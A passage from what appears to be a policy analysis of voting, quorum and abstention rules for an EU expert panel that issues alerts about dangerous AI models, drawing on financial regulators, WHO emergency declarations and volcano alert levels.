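Leaving recused members out of the count creates a different problem, because removing opponents then helps an alert pass. With 28 members in favour and 32 against, an alert fails. If five of the opponents are recused, 28 of the remaining 55 are a majority. The person who rules on conflicts could change the result in either direction, and in the EU that person works in a secretariat that the AI Office helps to run. It would be safer to settle conflicts for each major provider before anyone knows how members would vote. The European Commission already publishes members' declarations of interest, so outsiders could check these rulings.

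The US Federal Reserve Board leaves recused members out when it calculates a quorum. Its *Rules of Organization* (2017) introduced this exclusion together with a stricter quorum, because a board with only three or four members in office might otherwise be unable to meet when one of them had a conflict. The exclusion changes only how many members must take part, not how many yes votes are needed when a law requires a fixed number.

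### Abstentions

An abstaining member takes part but votes neither yes nor no. Suppose 44 of 60 members attend, and 22 vote for an alert, 14 vote against it and eight abstain.

| Rule | Yes votes needed | Result with 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all members | 31 | Fails |
| Majority of members present | 23 | Fails |
| Majority of votes cast | 19 | Passes |

The EBA (2013), the EU's banking authority, chose the last of these in its rules of procedure. A proposal passed if more members voted for it than against it, and abstentions did not count. One vote in favour would therefore be enough if everyone else in the room abstained.

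When abstentions count as votes against, experts who abstain can help defeat a warning without saying that the model is safe. Experts also have a reason to guess on questions they know little about. Suppose 15 specialists are each right 90% of the time about a danger, and the other 45 members are each right half the time. If all 60 vote, a majority rule misses about 6% of dangerous models. If the 45 abstain and only votes cast count, the specialists miss about one in 30,000. If the 45 abstain but the warning still needs 31 yes votes, it can never pass, because only 15 people are voting.

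*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) similarly showed that poorly informed voters in an election can do best by abstaining, even when voting is no burden, because this leaves the decision to people who know more. The example above assumes, however, that the 15 specialists make their mistakes independently. If they trained in the same few laboratories, they could all be wrong together, so it would be sensible to require a minimum number of yes votes. A panel could also ask abstaining members to record whether they lacked expertise, lacked evidence or had a conflict of interest. The AI Office would learn more from "15 in favour, none against, 45 without the expertise to judge" than from "15 of 60 in favour".

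### Proxies, written votes and silence

A panel can reduce absences by letting members vote without attending. The management board of the EMA, the EU's medicines agency, gives an absent member's vote to an alternate or, if there is none, to another member as a *proxy*. Its quorum is two-thirds of its members, present or represented. Proxies suit a board whose members represent governments, since a colleague can deliver a government's position, but they are a poor fit for experts because one person's judgement then counts twice. If 40 experts attend and ten of them also carry a proxy, the panel records 50 votes. If all 40 judge equally well and independently, those 50 votes are about as informative as 36 votes from separate experts, fewer than the 40 the panel would have had without proxies.

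The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which warns EU governments and supervisors about dangers building up in the financial system, is stricter. Its 2010 founding regulation requires members to attend in person and lets them appoint an alternate only if they cannot attend for at least three months. The EU's AI panel also forbids delegation but can meet partly online, as it did on 23 November. Its rules of procedure should state that members who join by video count as present and may vote.

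Written votes let every expert take part without travelling, but members who vote early may miss an important objection or vote on a draft that later changes. The panel could hold a short online discussion, send everyone the final text and a summary of the discussion, and keep the ballot open for another day or two. Members should be able to change their votes until the ballot closes.

The silence procedure deals with absent members by counting their silence as consent. EU financial supervisors have used a version of it for some decisions. Members get eight working days to respond, and the text passes unless a majority of voting members object. Any three objections to the procedure itself send the decision to a meeting. Without this three-objection rule, a panel of 60 could issue an alert even if 25 members objected, because stopping it would take 31 objections. A drafter who wanted to avoid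 scrutiny could also circulate the text in August, when many members may be on holiday.

With the safeguard, the panel would rarely decide anything important by silence. Suppose half of the members read each draft and 40% of those readers object even when the model is dangerous. Only about one in 5,000 alerts about dangerous models would then draw fewer than three objections, so nearly all of them would go to a meeting. The procedure makes more sense for uncontroversial corrections to an alert the panel has already issued.

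Treating silence as a vote against is no better, since a silent member may simply not have read the email. The European Commission's regulation requires experts to respond to requests from the chair and the secretariat. A chair could use this duty to press members for an explicit yes, no or abstention.

### Blocking a vote by staying away

A quorum is meant to stop a handful of members from acting in everyone's name, but it also lets opponents block a warning without a majority. Suppose a panel of 60 has a quorum of 40 and decides by a majority of votes cast. Eleven members are ill or travelling, 30 of the rest favour a warning and 19 oppose it. If all 49 attend, the warning passes. If ten of the opponents stay away, only 39 members attend and the vote is invalid.

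In Italy, for example, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of the electorate votes. Before a 2005 referendum on assisted reproduction, leaders of the Catholic Church urged people not to vote. Most of those who voted wanted to relax the law, but turnout was about 26%, so the law stayed in force.

The EU's rule for alerts avoids this problem, because staying away has the same effect as voting no. The regulation sets no quorum and does not need one, since an alert requires 31 yes votes and so at least 31 members must take part. A higher quorum in the panel's own rules would do harm. If 40 members had to attend, 21 could block an alert by staying away, even if the other 39 all supported it.

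Some EU bodies can call a second meeting when the first lacks a quorum. The Supervisory Board of the ECB, which oversees the euro area's largest banks, normally needs two-thirds of its voting members for a quorum. If too few attend, the chair may call an extraordinary meeting that can vote without one. The EBA's 2013 rules allowed the same. A boycott can therefore only delay a decision, unless the chair chooses not to call the second meeting. For an AI panel, a week's delay could matter if a provider is about to release a model's weights.

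A minimum number of yes votes would cause less delay. For example, a warning could pass if more members voted for it than against it and at least 15 supported it. Opponents would gain nothing by staying away, because each absence would remove a vote against. The minimum would matter only when fewer than 28 members voted. The panel would need to give everyone notice of the vote, or 15 supporters could arrange one while their opponents were travelling.

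The rules must also specify who can call a vote, since a chair who never schedules one can block a warning as effectively as a boycott. Three members of the ECB's Supervisory Board can force a vote, and a third of the ESRB's voting members can request an extraordinary meeting. Any member of the EU's AI panel may prepare an alert, but the regulation doesn't specify who can put it to a vote.

### How financial authorities set their quorums and majorities

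The Federal Open Market Committee, the US central bank's rate-setting body, has 12 seats. According to its *Rules of Organization* (2016), the governors of the Federal Reserve Board hold seven and representatives of the regional Reserve Banks hold five. The committee needs seven members for a quorum, including at least one Reserve Bank representative. If fewer than seven members are in office, all of them must take part.

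The condition about Reserve Banks prevents the seven governors from meeting as a quorum on their own, but it also lets the five representatives prevent a vote by all staying away. An AI panel that required a biosecurity expert to be present for votes on biological risks would face the same trade-off. It should name several eligible experts, so that one person's illness cannot stop a warning.

For many years, the Federal Reserve's seven-seat Board of Governors had a quorum of four. In 2003 the Board switched to a majority of the members in office, with an exception for a board of five, so that it could function when many seats were empty. In 2017 it returned to four, or all members if three or fewer are in office. The Board explained that vacancies had complicated routine business because it relies on committees of three, probably because any three of four governors in office would have made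 up a quorum of the whole Board.

If the chair decides that an emergency cannot wait for the full Board, a majority of the members in office is a quorum. This emergency rule helps only when the Board has fewer than six members, because with six or seven governors in office a majority is four, the same as the normal quorum. An emergency quorum would be more useful to an AI panel of 60, but the right to declare an emergency would then give the chair considerable power.

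The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee each have one vote under the Bank of England Act 1998, and the governor has a casting vote in a tie. The Bank publishes how each member voted. The governor can be outvoted, as Mervyn King was in August 2005, when the committee voted five to four to cut interest rates. Publishing individual votes makes members answerable for their own judgement and shows outsiders how divided the committee was. On an AI panel it would also expose members to pressure from providers, so publishing only the totals may be wiser.

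The ESRB is the closest model for an AI warning panel, because it too issues warnings that other authorities must act on. Under the 2010 regulation on EUR-Lex, it can issue a warning by a simple majority of the voting members present, with the chair breaking ties, but it needs two-thirds of the votes cast to publish a warning or adopt a recommendation. Recipients of a recommendation must act on it or justify not doing so.

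Both votes normally need a quorum of two-thirds. If too few members attend, the chair may call an extraordinary meeting with a quorum of one-third. That meeting can issue a warning but cannot publish it, because publication always needs a two-thirds quorum. Public warnings can do harm, for example by causing investors to pull their money out of a country's banks, so it makes sense to require broader support for them. The same reasoning applies to a public alert about an AI model.

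The ESRB bases the majority for issuing a warning on members present, and the majority for publishing one on votes cast. Suppose 40 members attend, of whom 19 vote yes, nine vote no and 12 abstain. The 19 yes votes fall short of the 21 needed to issue a warning, but if abstentions do not count as votes cast, they are enough to publish one. A new panel should use the same denominator for both votes.

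US law sets much higher thresholds for two decisions with immediate financial effects. Under the Federal Reserve Act, emergency lending to firms other than ordinary banks needs the votes of at least five governors. When two of the Board's seven seats are empty, all five remaining governors must agree, so one absence could block a loan. Congress therefore allowed the available governors to act by unanimous vote if the others cannot be reached in time, provided at least two are available. The Board used this exception on 14 March 2008, when four of its five members approved an emergency loan for the investment bank Bear Stearns while the fifth was travelling.

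The other decision is to place a large financial firm that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of US regulators, can do this under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Two-thirds of the voting members "then serving" must agree, including the Treasury secretary, who chairs the council. With all ten seats filled, that is seven votes. "Then serving" excludes vacant seats but apparently not recused members, so if one of the ten were recused, seven of the remaining nine, or 78%, would have to agree.

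The next table applies each rule to a panel of 60 at the lowest turnout the rule allows, assuming everyone present votes. For the Federal Open Market Committee, it also assumes that a majority of those present decides.

| Decision | Rule | Fewest yes votes in a panel of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| ESRB warning, second meeting | Majority of those present, quorum of one-third | 11 |
| Federal Open Market Committee decision | Majority of those present, quorum of 7 in 12 | 18 |
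| ESRB warning, normal meeting | Majority of those present, quorum of two-thirds | 21 |
| Publication of an ESRB warning | Two-thirds of votes cast, quorum of two-thirds | 27 |
| EU qualified alert about an AI model | Majority of members | 31 |
| US designation of a risky firm | Two-thirds of members serving | 40 |
| US emergency lending | Five of seven members | 43 |

Bodies that only warn need the fewest votes, and those that commit money or impose supervision need the most. This fits the evidence bar, since the harm from a mistake rises in roughly the same order. A qualified alert resembles an unpublished ESRB warning because it stays confidential and leaves the decision to someone else. Yet it needs more votes than the ESRB needs to publish a warning, possibly in part because ESRB warnings often concern a whole country or market, while an alert can name a single company's model.

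In the example of independent voters, a meeting of 20 that needs a majority of 11 to issue a warning misses 24% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm over fewer than one safe model in 1,000. When 48 members vote and 31 must agree, the panel misses 69% of dangerous models. The small meeting's main weakness is that 20 people who attend at short notice may share an opinion about the case.

### Do larger majorities take longer?

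Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, and John Morgan tested whether committees decide more slowly than individuals. *Are Two Heads Better than One?* (2005) describes their two experiments, in which Princeton students made decisions alone and in groups of five. Some group rounds used majority rule and others required unanimity.

In the first experiment, players watched a computer draw balls from an urn that was half red and half blue. At an unknown moment the mix changed to 70% of one colour and 30% of the other. Players had to detect the change and its direction, and they lost points for waiting. If seven of the ten balls drawn after a change were blue, the odds that the urn had turned mostly blue, compared with no change, rose by a factor of only about 2.3. An expert who watches a series of minor incidents for signs that a model has become dangerous faces a similar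 problem.

In the second experiment, players set interest rates in a simulated economy and had to respond to a shock whose timing they did not know. The two experiments had very similar results. Groups made better decisions than individuals and were not significantly slower. Groups that had to be unanimous were not significantly slower than groups that decided by majority.

Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot repeated the test at the Bank of England with students from the London School of Economics (*Committees Versus Individuals*, 2005). Committees of five again did better than individuals, partly because the majority could outvote members who played badly. A further significant part of the gain seemed to come from members learning from one another's interest-rate choices, which supports holding a straw poll before the binding vote.

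In *Leadership in Groups* (2008), Blinder and Morgan found little difference in performance between groups of four and groups of eight. If that holds for experts, a panel of 60 could let a smaller group vote in an emergency without losing much accuracy, as long as that group included members with the relevant expertise.

Evidence from real central banks is less favourable to large majorities. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2010), in *Monetary Policy by Committee*, compared four models of how committees decide. In these models, either the median member's preference prevails, the chair controls the agenda, the chair decides alone, or the interest rate stays where it is unless a supermajority agrees to change it. They fitted each model to the rate decisions of the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England, the Bank of Canada and Sweden's Riksbank. The supermajority model fitted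 best for all five, including those that formally decide by simple majority.

A supermajority rule causes inertia because disagreement favours the existing policy. If six of nine members think the rate is too low, a simple majority rule raises it, but a rule requiring seven votes leaves it unchanged until one more member sees enough evidence to agree. The study also suggests that a committee's habits can override its written threshold. An AI panel with a threshold of 31 might wait until 40 or 45 members agreed, because the chair wanted to present a united front.

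Riboni and Ruge-Murcia inferred the supermajority from the interest rates that committees set, without observing their deliberations. Central banks may also move slowly for other reasons, such as to avoid unsettling markets, and part of that caution could look like a need for consensus. Still, the finding comes from professionals making real decisions, whereas the students in the experiments had only points and small payments at stake.

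### From interest rates to rare warnings

The laboratory result on speed probably does not apply to a large expert panel. Blinder and Morgan measured delay by how much evidence a group saw before it acted, not by elapsed time. Their students sat in the same room, saw the same data and wanted the same score. Sixty part-time experts in different countries may need days to arrange a meeting, and experts who require different amounts of evidence could disagree indefinitely. A unanimity rule, which did not slow the students, could leave such a panel deadlocked.

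The experiments also had no absent members, so they don't show how to set a quorum. Their finding that groups outperform individuals is more likely to apply to warning panels, because members of any committee can outvote a careless colleague in the same way. But the students played many rounds and received a score for each, while a warning panel may vote on a few models a year and never find out whether it was right.

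Inertia is likely to do more damage on a warning panel than on a rate-setting committee. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England each schedule eight rate decisions a year, so a committee that fails to agree can try again in about six weeks. It can also correct small errors in the rate later. A panel that fails to agree on a warning may have no other vote scheduled, and some harms cannot be undone. Suppose 31 members are convinced and three more become convinced each week. Waiting for 40 would take another three weeks, and a provider could release a model in that time.

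A false alarm is also harder to reverse than a quarter-point rise in interest rates, because withdrawing an alert does not make customers or journalists forget a leaked accusation. This supports a high threshold for public warnings, but is a weaker argument against a low threshold for confidential alerts. To limit inertia, the panel could schedule a second vote whenever an alert fails by a few votes, and hold it sooner if new evidence arrives.

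## Deciding who has the last word: the WHO's emergency committees

Under the rules compared so far, a warning with too few votes does not go out. At the WHO, expert committees advise on whether to declare a PHEIC, the formal global alert, but the Director-General, who heads the organisation, decides. The current Director-General has declared one emergency when most of the committee was against it, and another before the committee had met.

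### How the WHO declares an emergency

The procedure comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries (WHO, *International Health Regulations*). An event qualifies if it is extraordinary, endangers other countries through the international spread of disease, and may require a coordinated international response. The current text (WHO, *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024) sets no probability threshold for these criteria, so committee members have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough, as the EU's AI experts do.

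The Director-General picks the members of each committee from a roster of experts, convenes the meeting and supplies the documents. At least one member should be an expert nominated by the affected country. The country may also present its views to the committee, but it cannot have the meeting postponed to do so. An AI panel could give providers the same right to be heard without letting them delay a vote.

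The committee's role depends on whether the affected country agrees with the Director-General that an emergency is under way. If it does, under the Regulations the committee gives its views on *temporary recommendations*. These are non-binding measures, such as screening travellers, which expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. If the country and the Director-General have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee must also consider whether there is an emergency. Until 2026, Directors-General always consulted the committee before declaring an emergency.

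The Regulations don't explain why the Director-General has the final say, but several reasons are plausible. *Pandemics, Expertise and Deliberation at the International Level* (Villarreal, 2022) notes that the committee is a consultative body that exists only for one event. A declaration can disrupt travel and trade, and the Director-General, unlike the experts, answers to governments for that. One person can also act faster than a committee.

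However, the committee cannot meet unless the Director-General convenes it. An official who doesn't want the experts' advice can choose not to ask for it, and outsiders may never learn that anyone considered a meeting. In the EU, by contrast, any member of the AI panel can start preparing an alert.

### Consensus instead of a vote

The rules of procedure for the WHO's expert committees, in WHO's *Basic Documents*, require two-thirds of members to be present and state that "scientific questions shall not be submitted to a vote". Members who disagree can have their opinions and reasons included in the report. Since the 2024 amendments, the Regulations have stated explicitly that these rules apply to emergency committees.

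The ban on voting makes sense for a question such as how a virus spreads, where the reasons are more useful to an official than a vote count. But whether an outbreak is an emergency is only partly a scientific question, because it also depends on how much disruption an alert is worth. The rules do allow voting in a separate Review Committee, which advises on how the Regulations are working and decides by a majority of members present and voting.

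Without a vote, members look for consensus, and some have believed they needed it. Jee (2020), a member of the COVID-19 committee, wrote in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that a declaration "requires a consensus". The Regulations do not require one, so this was a habit, like the central banks' unwritten supermajorities.

A habit of seeking consensus makes missed warnings much more likely. Suppose each of 15 members independently favours a declaration in 60% of real emergencies. A majority of at least eight would favour it in 79% of those emergencies, but 13 or more would in only 3%. Discussion would persuade some of the doubters, so the real gap would be smaller.

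After COVID-19, a review of the Regulations recommended that committees should not have to reach consensus. *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions* (Dolea, 2023) reports that the committee's report to the Director-General now presents divergent views without naming the members who hold them. An AI panel could do the same, so that officials see the disagreement but providers do not know whom to lobby.

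By 2023, Directors-General had convened committees for ten events and declared seven emergencies, according to Dolea. They did not declare emergencies over the respiratory disease MERS, yellow fever in 2016 or a small Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in 2018. Neither the yellow fever nor the Ebola outbreak became a global crisis, so not declaring an emergency seems to have been right in at least those two cases.

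### Influenza in 2009

Margaret Chan, then Director-General, declared the first PHEIC on 25 April 2009 over a new strain of H1N1 influenza. Laboratories had confirmed only a few dozen cases, in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries, Chan declared a pandemic under a separate scale for influenza. Governments bought large stocks of vaccine, but most patients had mild illness and much of the vaccine went unused.

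The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, accused the WHO of exaggerating the danger and wasting public money. Critics also suspected that drug companies had influenced the committee's advice, and the WHO made that suspicion harder to refute by keeping most members' names secret. In 2011, a review led by Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy. The amended Regulations require the Director-General to send the committee's composition and views to every country.

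Whether this was a false alarm depends on how one reads the warning. The PHEIC criteria concern international spread, and the virus did spread around the world. It was less deadly than many people had feared, though Dawood and colleagues later estimated that it killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. An alert about an AI model could avoid part of this dispute by stating both how likely and how severe the expected harm is.

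### Two late declarations on Ebola

Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak in March 2014. In June, Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity working in the area, said the epidemic was out of control. Chan did not declare an emergency until 8 August, by which time countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

The committee did not cause this delay, since Chan first convened it on 6 August and its members unanimously advised a declaration within two days. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried about antagonising the affected countries. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking called the delay unjustifiable. No voting threshold could have prevented it, because the WHO had not yet consulted the committee.

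During the 2018–19 epidemic in the DRC, by contrast, the committee met early but repeatedly advised against a declaration. There were about 200 cases when it did so on 17 October 2018, about 1,200 when it did so again in April 2019, and about 2,100 on 14 June, after the disease had spread to Uganda. The committee supported a declaration in July, after about 2,500 cases and nearly 1,700 deaths. By then a patient had reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

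In June, the committee had accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and could spread internationally. It advised against a declaration because it thought one would not improve the response, and its acting chair warned that there was a lot to lose. Countries might have closed their borders, for example, which would have hurt the local economy and impeded aid.

These concerns are reasonable, but they are about the harm an alert might do rather than the danger of the outbreak. In terms of the earlier formula, members were judging *C* as well as *p*. The epidemic stayed almost entirely within the DRC and ended in June 2020, so the refusals may have done less harm than the nine-month delay suggests.

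### COVID-19 in January 2020

The COVID-19 committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when laboratories had confirmed nearly 600 cases, almost all of them in China. Its chair, Didier Houssin, said opinion was split almost evenly. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, accepted the committee's advice to wait, which Jee attributes to the lack of consensus. When Tedros reconvened the committee on 30 January, there were about 7,800 confirmed cases, some of them in 18 countries outside China. The committee now advised a declaration, and Tedros made one the same day.

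Confirmed cases had risen about thirteenfold in a week, partly because of more testing. An independent panel under Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. But the panel found that many governments then did little during February. An earlier declaration would have gained about a week, which would have helped only if governments had used it.

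### Mpox in 2022

Mpox, a viral disease then called monkeypox, had circulated in parts of Africa for decades when it began to spread in May 2022 in countries that had never reported it. When the emergency committee first met on 23 June, 47 countries had reported 3,040 cases since the start of May. A few members disagreed, but the committee advised "by consensus" against a declaration, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022), which records no vote. Tedros followed the advice.

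The committee nevertheless unanimously acknowledged "the emergency nature of the event". It also listed developments that should lead to a new assessment, including faster growth, more severe illness and more cases among children or pregnant women. An AI panel that decides against an alert could draw up a similar list, so members don't have to argue later about whether to reopen the case.

Tedros reconvened the committee on 21 July, and 15 of its 16 members took part. By the day before, 72 countries had reported 14,533 cases and five deaths, and the number of cases had doubled about every 12 days since June. Members reviewed nine considerations from the first meeting and found that two had changed significantly: more countries were reporting their first cases, and case numbers had risen in parts of West and Central Africa. They could not agree on what to advise.

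WHO (2022) published the arguments on both sides. Supporters of a declaration thought the outbreak met all three criteria and that the true number of cases was higher than reported. They also argued that nobody fully understood how the virus was spreading, and that the disease might become permanently established around the world. They expected a declaration to help raise money and secure fair access to vaccines.

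Opponents pointed out that the WHO still rated the global risk "moderate", as it had in June. Illness was usually mild, and outbreaks in some countries showed early signs of stabilising. Most patients were men who had sex with several male partners, so targeted measures could still stop the outbreak. Opponents also feared that a declaration would increase stigma, especially in countries that criminalise homosexuality, and create needless demand for scarce vaccine.

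Tedros told reporters that nine committee members opposed declaring monkeypox an emergency and six were in favour, according to Reuters' *WHO's Tedros acted as tie-breaker to break disagreement over Monkeypox designation*. He declared an emergency anyway on 23 July, putting the number of cases at more than 16,000. He described himself as a tie-breaker, although a majority of the members had opposed a declaration.

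A binding majority vote would have blocked this declaration. A rule that let one third of the members trigger an alert would have produced it without the Director-General, because six of the 16 members, just over a third, supported it.

It is hard to tell whether Tedros was right. By the time he ended the emergency in May 2023, countries had reported more than 87,000 cases and about 140 deaths. The supporters had correctly predicted that the outbreak would keep growing, and the opponents that few patients would die. Weekly cases peaked in August 2022, a few weeks after the declaration. Vaccination and changes in sexual behaviour probably explain much of the decline, and both had begun before the declaration.

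In January 2020, Tedros delayed declaring COVID-19 an emergency when the committee was almost evenly split, but in July 2022 he declared one for mpox even though a clear majority of that committee was against it. The Regulations gave him the same power both times, so how he chose to use it mattered more than the balance of opinion. He had faced heavy criticism for being slow over COVID-19, which may have made him readier to declare an emergency for mpox.

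### Declaring first and consulting afterwards

On 17 May 2026, Director-General Tedros declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, in the DRC and Uganda. The committee met two days later and agreed. This was the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC before convening a committee, according to WHO (2026).

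The evidence was still limited. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) lists eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the DRC's Ituri province. Uganda had confirmed two more cases in its capital, Kampala, both in travellers with no apparent link to each other. Eight of the first 13 samples from Ituri had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak. There was no approved vaccine or treatment.

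Tedros used the provision that applies when the affected countries agree with the Director-General. The provision was not new, since Dolea had described it in 2023. A lawyer could still object that the Regulations require the Director-General to consider the committee's advice, among other things, and that the committee had given none by 17 May. The committee agreed two days later, which made this objection less important in practice.

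The quick declaration did not contain the epidemic. The committee counted about 5,000 cases in the DRC by 18 August, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). By 17 November there were 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)). The virus had been circulating for some time before anyone detected it, and armed conflict kept response teams away from many patients. Asking the committee first might have delayed the declaration by only two days, so we can learn little from this case about how much harm the early declaration prevented.

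The table compares the six emergencies.

| Emergency | Committee first met | Declaration | Reported cases at declaration | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | A few dozen confirmed | Little delay |
| Ebola, West Africa | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | About 1,700 | Director-General did not convene the committee |
| Ebola, DRC | 17 October 2018 | July 2019 | About 2,500 | Committee advised against it three times |
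| COVID-19 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | About 7,800 | Committee was divided |
| Mpox | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | More than 16,000 | Committee advised against it, then could not agree |
| Bundibugyo Ebola | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected | Late detection |

Case counts are a poor way to compare how late the declarations were, because Ebola is far deadlier than mpox. The last column is more useful for designing a panel. The committee delayed three of the declarations through its advice, and the Director-General delayed one by not acting, so neither can be relied on to act early.

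### How consistently committees apply the criteria

In *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (2020), Mullen and colleagues reviewed 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks, noting which of the three criteria each statement cited and how it explained the decision. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently, and that many statements did not explain which criteria the event had met. Eccleston-Turner and Wenham argue in a 2021 book on emergency declarations that politics has influenced the declarations in ways the Regulations do not provide for.

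A badly explained decision can still be a good one, and different diseases may justify different decisions. But the mpox reports point to a deeper problem than poor drafting, which is that committee members were answering different questions. Some were asking whether the outbreak was an emergency, and others whether calling it one would help. Fear of stigma and of excess demand for vaccine both counted against a declaration, although neither is among the three criteria.

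An AI panel could ask these questions separately on its ballot. Each member would first estimate the probability that the model is dangerous in the way stated, then answer whether an alert would do more good than harm. Suppose 45 of 60 experts think a model is probably dangerous, but only 25 want an alert, because many fear that publicity would help attackers. The AI Office would see from the first answers that most of the experts were worried and could investigate quietly, whereas a single vote would show only that the alert had failed.

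### A higher tier, but no lower one

The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted amendments to the Regulations on 1 June 2024. They took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. The main change to the alert system was a new top tier, the *pandemic emergency*. To qualify, an event must already be a PHEIC and come from a communicable disease. It must also meet four conditions:

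- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves the whole of government and society.

The Director-General first decides whether there is a PHEIC and then whether it is also a pandemic emergency. In May 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC and ruled out a pandemic emergency in the same statement. The new, higher tier may have made the early declaration easier, because he could call for action without implying another COVID-19, but one case is not enough to establish this.

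Negotiators also considered an "early action alert" for events that needed a prompt response but did not yet meet the criteria for a PHEIC. The final text did not include it. The review after COVID-19 had proposed a similar notice that would tell countries how to stop an event from becoming a global crisis. According to Dolea, the WHO's view was that announcing a committee meeting already serves as an alert.

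A meeting notice can substitute for a lower tier of alert, but only weakly. In July 2022, opponents of the mpox declaration argued that convening the committee had already led many countries to respond. However, the notice does not tell governments what to do, and none is issued when the Director-General does not convene the committee, as in the spring of 2014. Governments added a tier for the worst events, although most of the delays had arisen between the first reports and the PHEIC.

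### Advisory and binding votes on AI models

The EU's rule for AI alerts is a hybrid, because the AI Office must respond to an alert but may close it. The office can also investigate a model without an alert.

An official with the last word can correct the panel by acting when it has failed to warn or by blocking a warning it wanted. These two corrections have very different effects. In the earlier example, the panel's 60 correlated members count as five independent voters and decide by majority, and 2% of models are dangerous.

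Suppose an official who can add warnings catches half of the dangerous models the panel missed but also warns about 5% of the safe models the panel correctly left alone. Suppose an official who can block warnings stops half of the panel's false alarms but also a fifth of its correct warnings. The last two columns give the total cost of errors per 1,000 models, using the same costs as before.

| Who decides | Missed warnings | False alarms | Cost if a warning opens an inquiry | Cost if a warning withdraws the model |
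|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's vote is final | 32% | 6% | 374 | 1,453 |
| Official may add warnings | 16% | 11% | 262 | 2,217 |
| Official may block warnings | 45% | 3% | 482 | 1,022 |

On these assumptions, an official should be able to open an inquiry without a request from the panel, but not block one the panel has requested. The official should also be able to refuse a withdrawal, but not impose one without the panel's support. Even with an official who can block mistakes, withdrawing models on a bare majority leads to a slightly greater loss than the 1,000 from never withdrawing any. The result depends on how good the official's judgement is, which nobody has measured for AI.

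The WHO cases fit the first half of this advice. A PHEIC is closer to an inquiry than to a withdrawal, since its recommendations are not binding. In these six emergencies, the Director-General overruled or bypassed the committee only to warn, and never refused to declare an emergency that the committee had advised. However, this record leaves out any outbreak for which a Director-General decided not to convene a committee, so it makes officials look more willing to warn than they are.

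The best argument for a binding vote is that officials face pressures that experts do not. The WHO depends on the cooperation of governments it may have to embarrass, as the emails from 2014 show. The European Commission enforces the AI Act but also wants companies to invest in European AI. A well-connected provider may also find it easier to persuade one senior official than 31 experts. A binding vote also makes clear who is responsible for a missed warning.

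However, a binding vote leaves nobody to correct the panel's mistakes. Experts can be slow to agree, share a blind spot or, as with mpox, disagree about drawbacks they have no special competence to judge. An official with the final say can also use information that arrives after the vote. If the official sees the full count, each vote adds a little to the case for or against a warning, even if it would not have changed the majority. This weakens the incentive, described earlier, for members to vote against their own evidence.

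For AI, it would make sense to combine the binding right to an inquiry suggested earlier with an advisory vote on stronger measures. If the panel recommended restricting or withdrawing a model, the Commission would decide, and it would have to publish its reasons if it refused. The panel's arguments could appear alongside those reasons without members' names, as in the mpox report, except for details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

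The 2026 Ebola declaration suggests an addition for urgent cases. If a provider were about to release the weights of a suspect model, the head of the AI Office could issue a provisional warning and convene the panel within 48 hours. The warning would lapse unless the panel confirmed it. Members might hesitate to contradict an official who had already gone public, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than advice given beforehand. Keeping the provisional warning confidential until they had voted would reduce that pressure.

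The panel must also be able to meet when the official doesn't want it to, which the WHO's experts could not do in 2014. If a few members can call a meeting themselves, the official cannot avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it.

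## Using several levels of warning: volcano alerts

A WHO committee that finds an outbreak worrying but not yet an emergency has no lower alert to recommend, because governments left the proposed intermediate tier out of the amended Regulations. Many volcano observatories, by contrast, use a scale of *alert levels* with intermediate steps, so they can report that a volcano has become more restless without nearby towns having to evacuate.

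### Why a single alarm forces a compromise

A panel with one yes-or-no alarm has to use the same evidence bar for every response. With the costs assumed earlier, the bar is about 2% for an inquiry and 29% for a withdrawal. Any single bar between them leads to too few inquiries, too many withdrawals, or both.

This example uses the same 1,000 models as the earlier one, 20 of them dangerous, with the same costs and the same middle and strict lines for test results. It also assumes that an inquiry prevents half the harm from a dangerous model and a withdrawal prevents all of it.

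| Rule | Loss from dangerous models | Loss from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry beyond the middle line | 550 | 98 | 648 |
| Withdrawal beyond the strict line | 410 | 196 | 606 |
| Inquiry beyond the middle line, withdrawal beyond the strict line | 255 | 284 | 539 |

Two warning levels reduce the total loss by 11% compared with the better of the two single alarms. The gain comes from AI models that fall between the two thresholds, where the evidence justifies questions but not a ban.

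### What the levels mean in the United States and New Zealand

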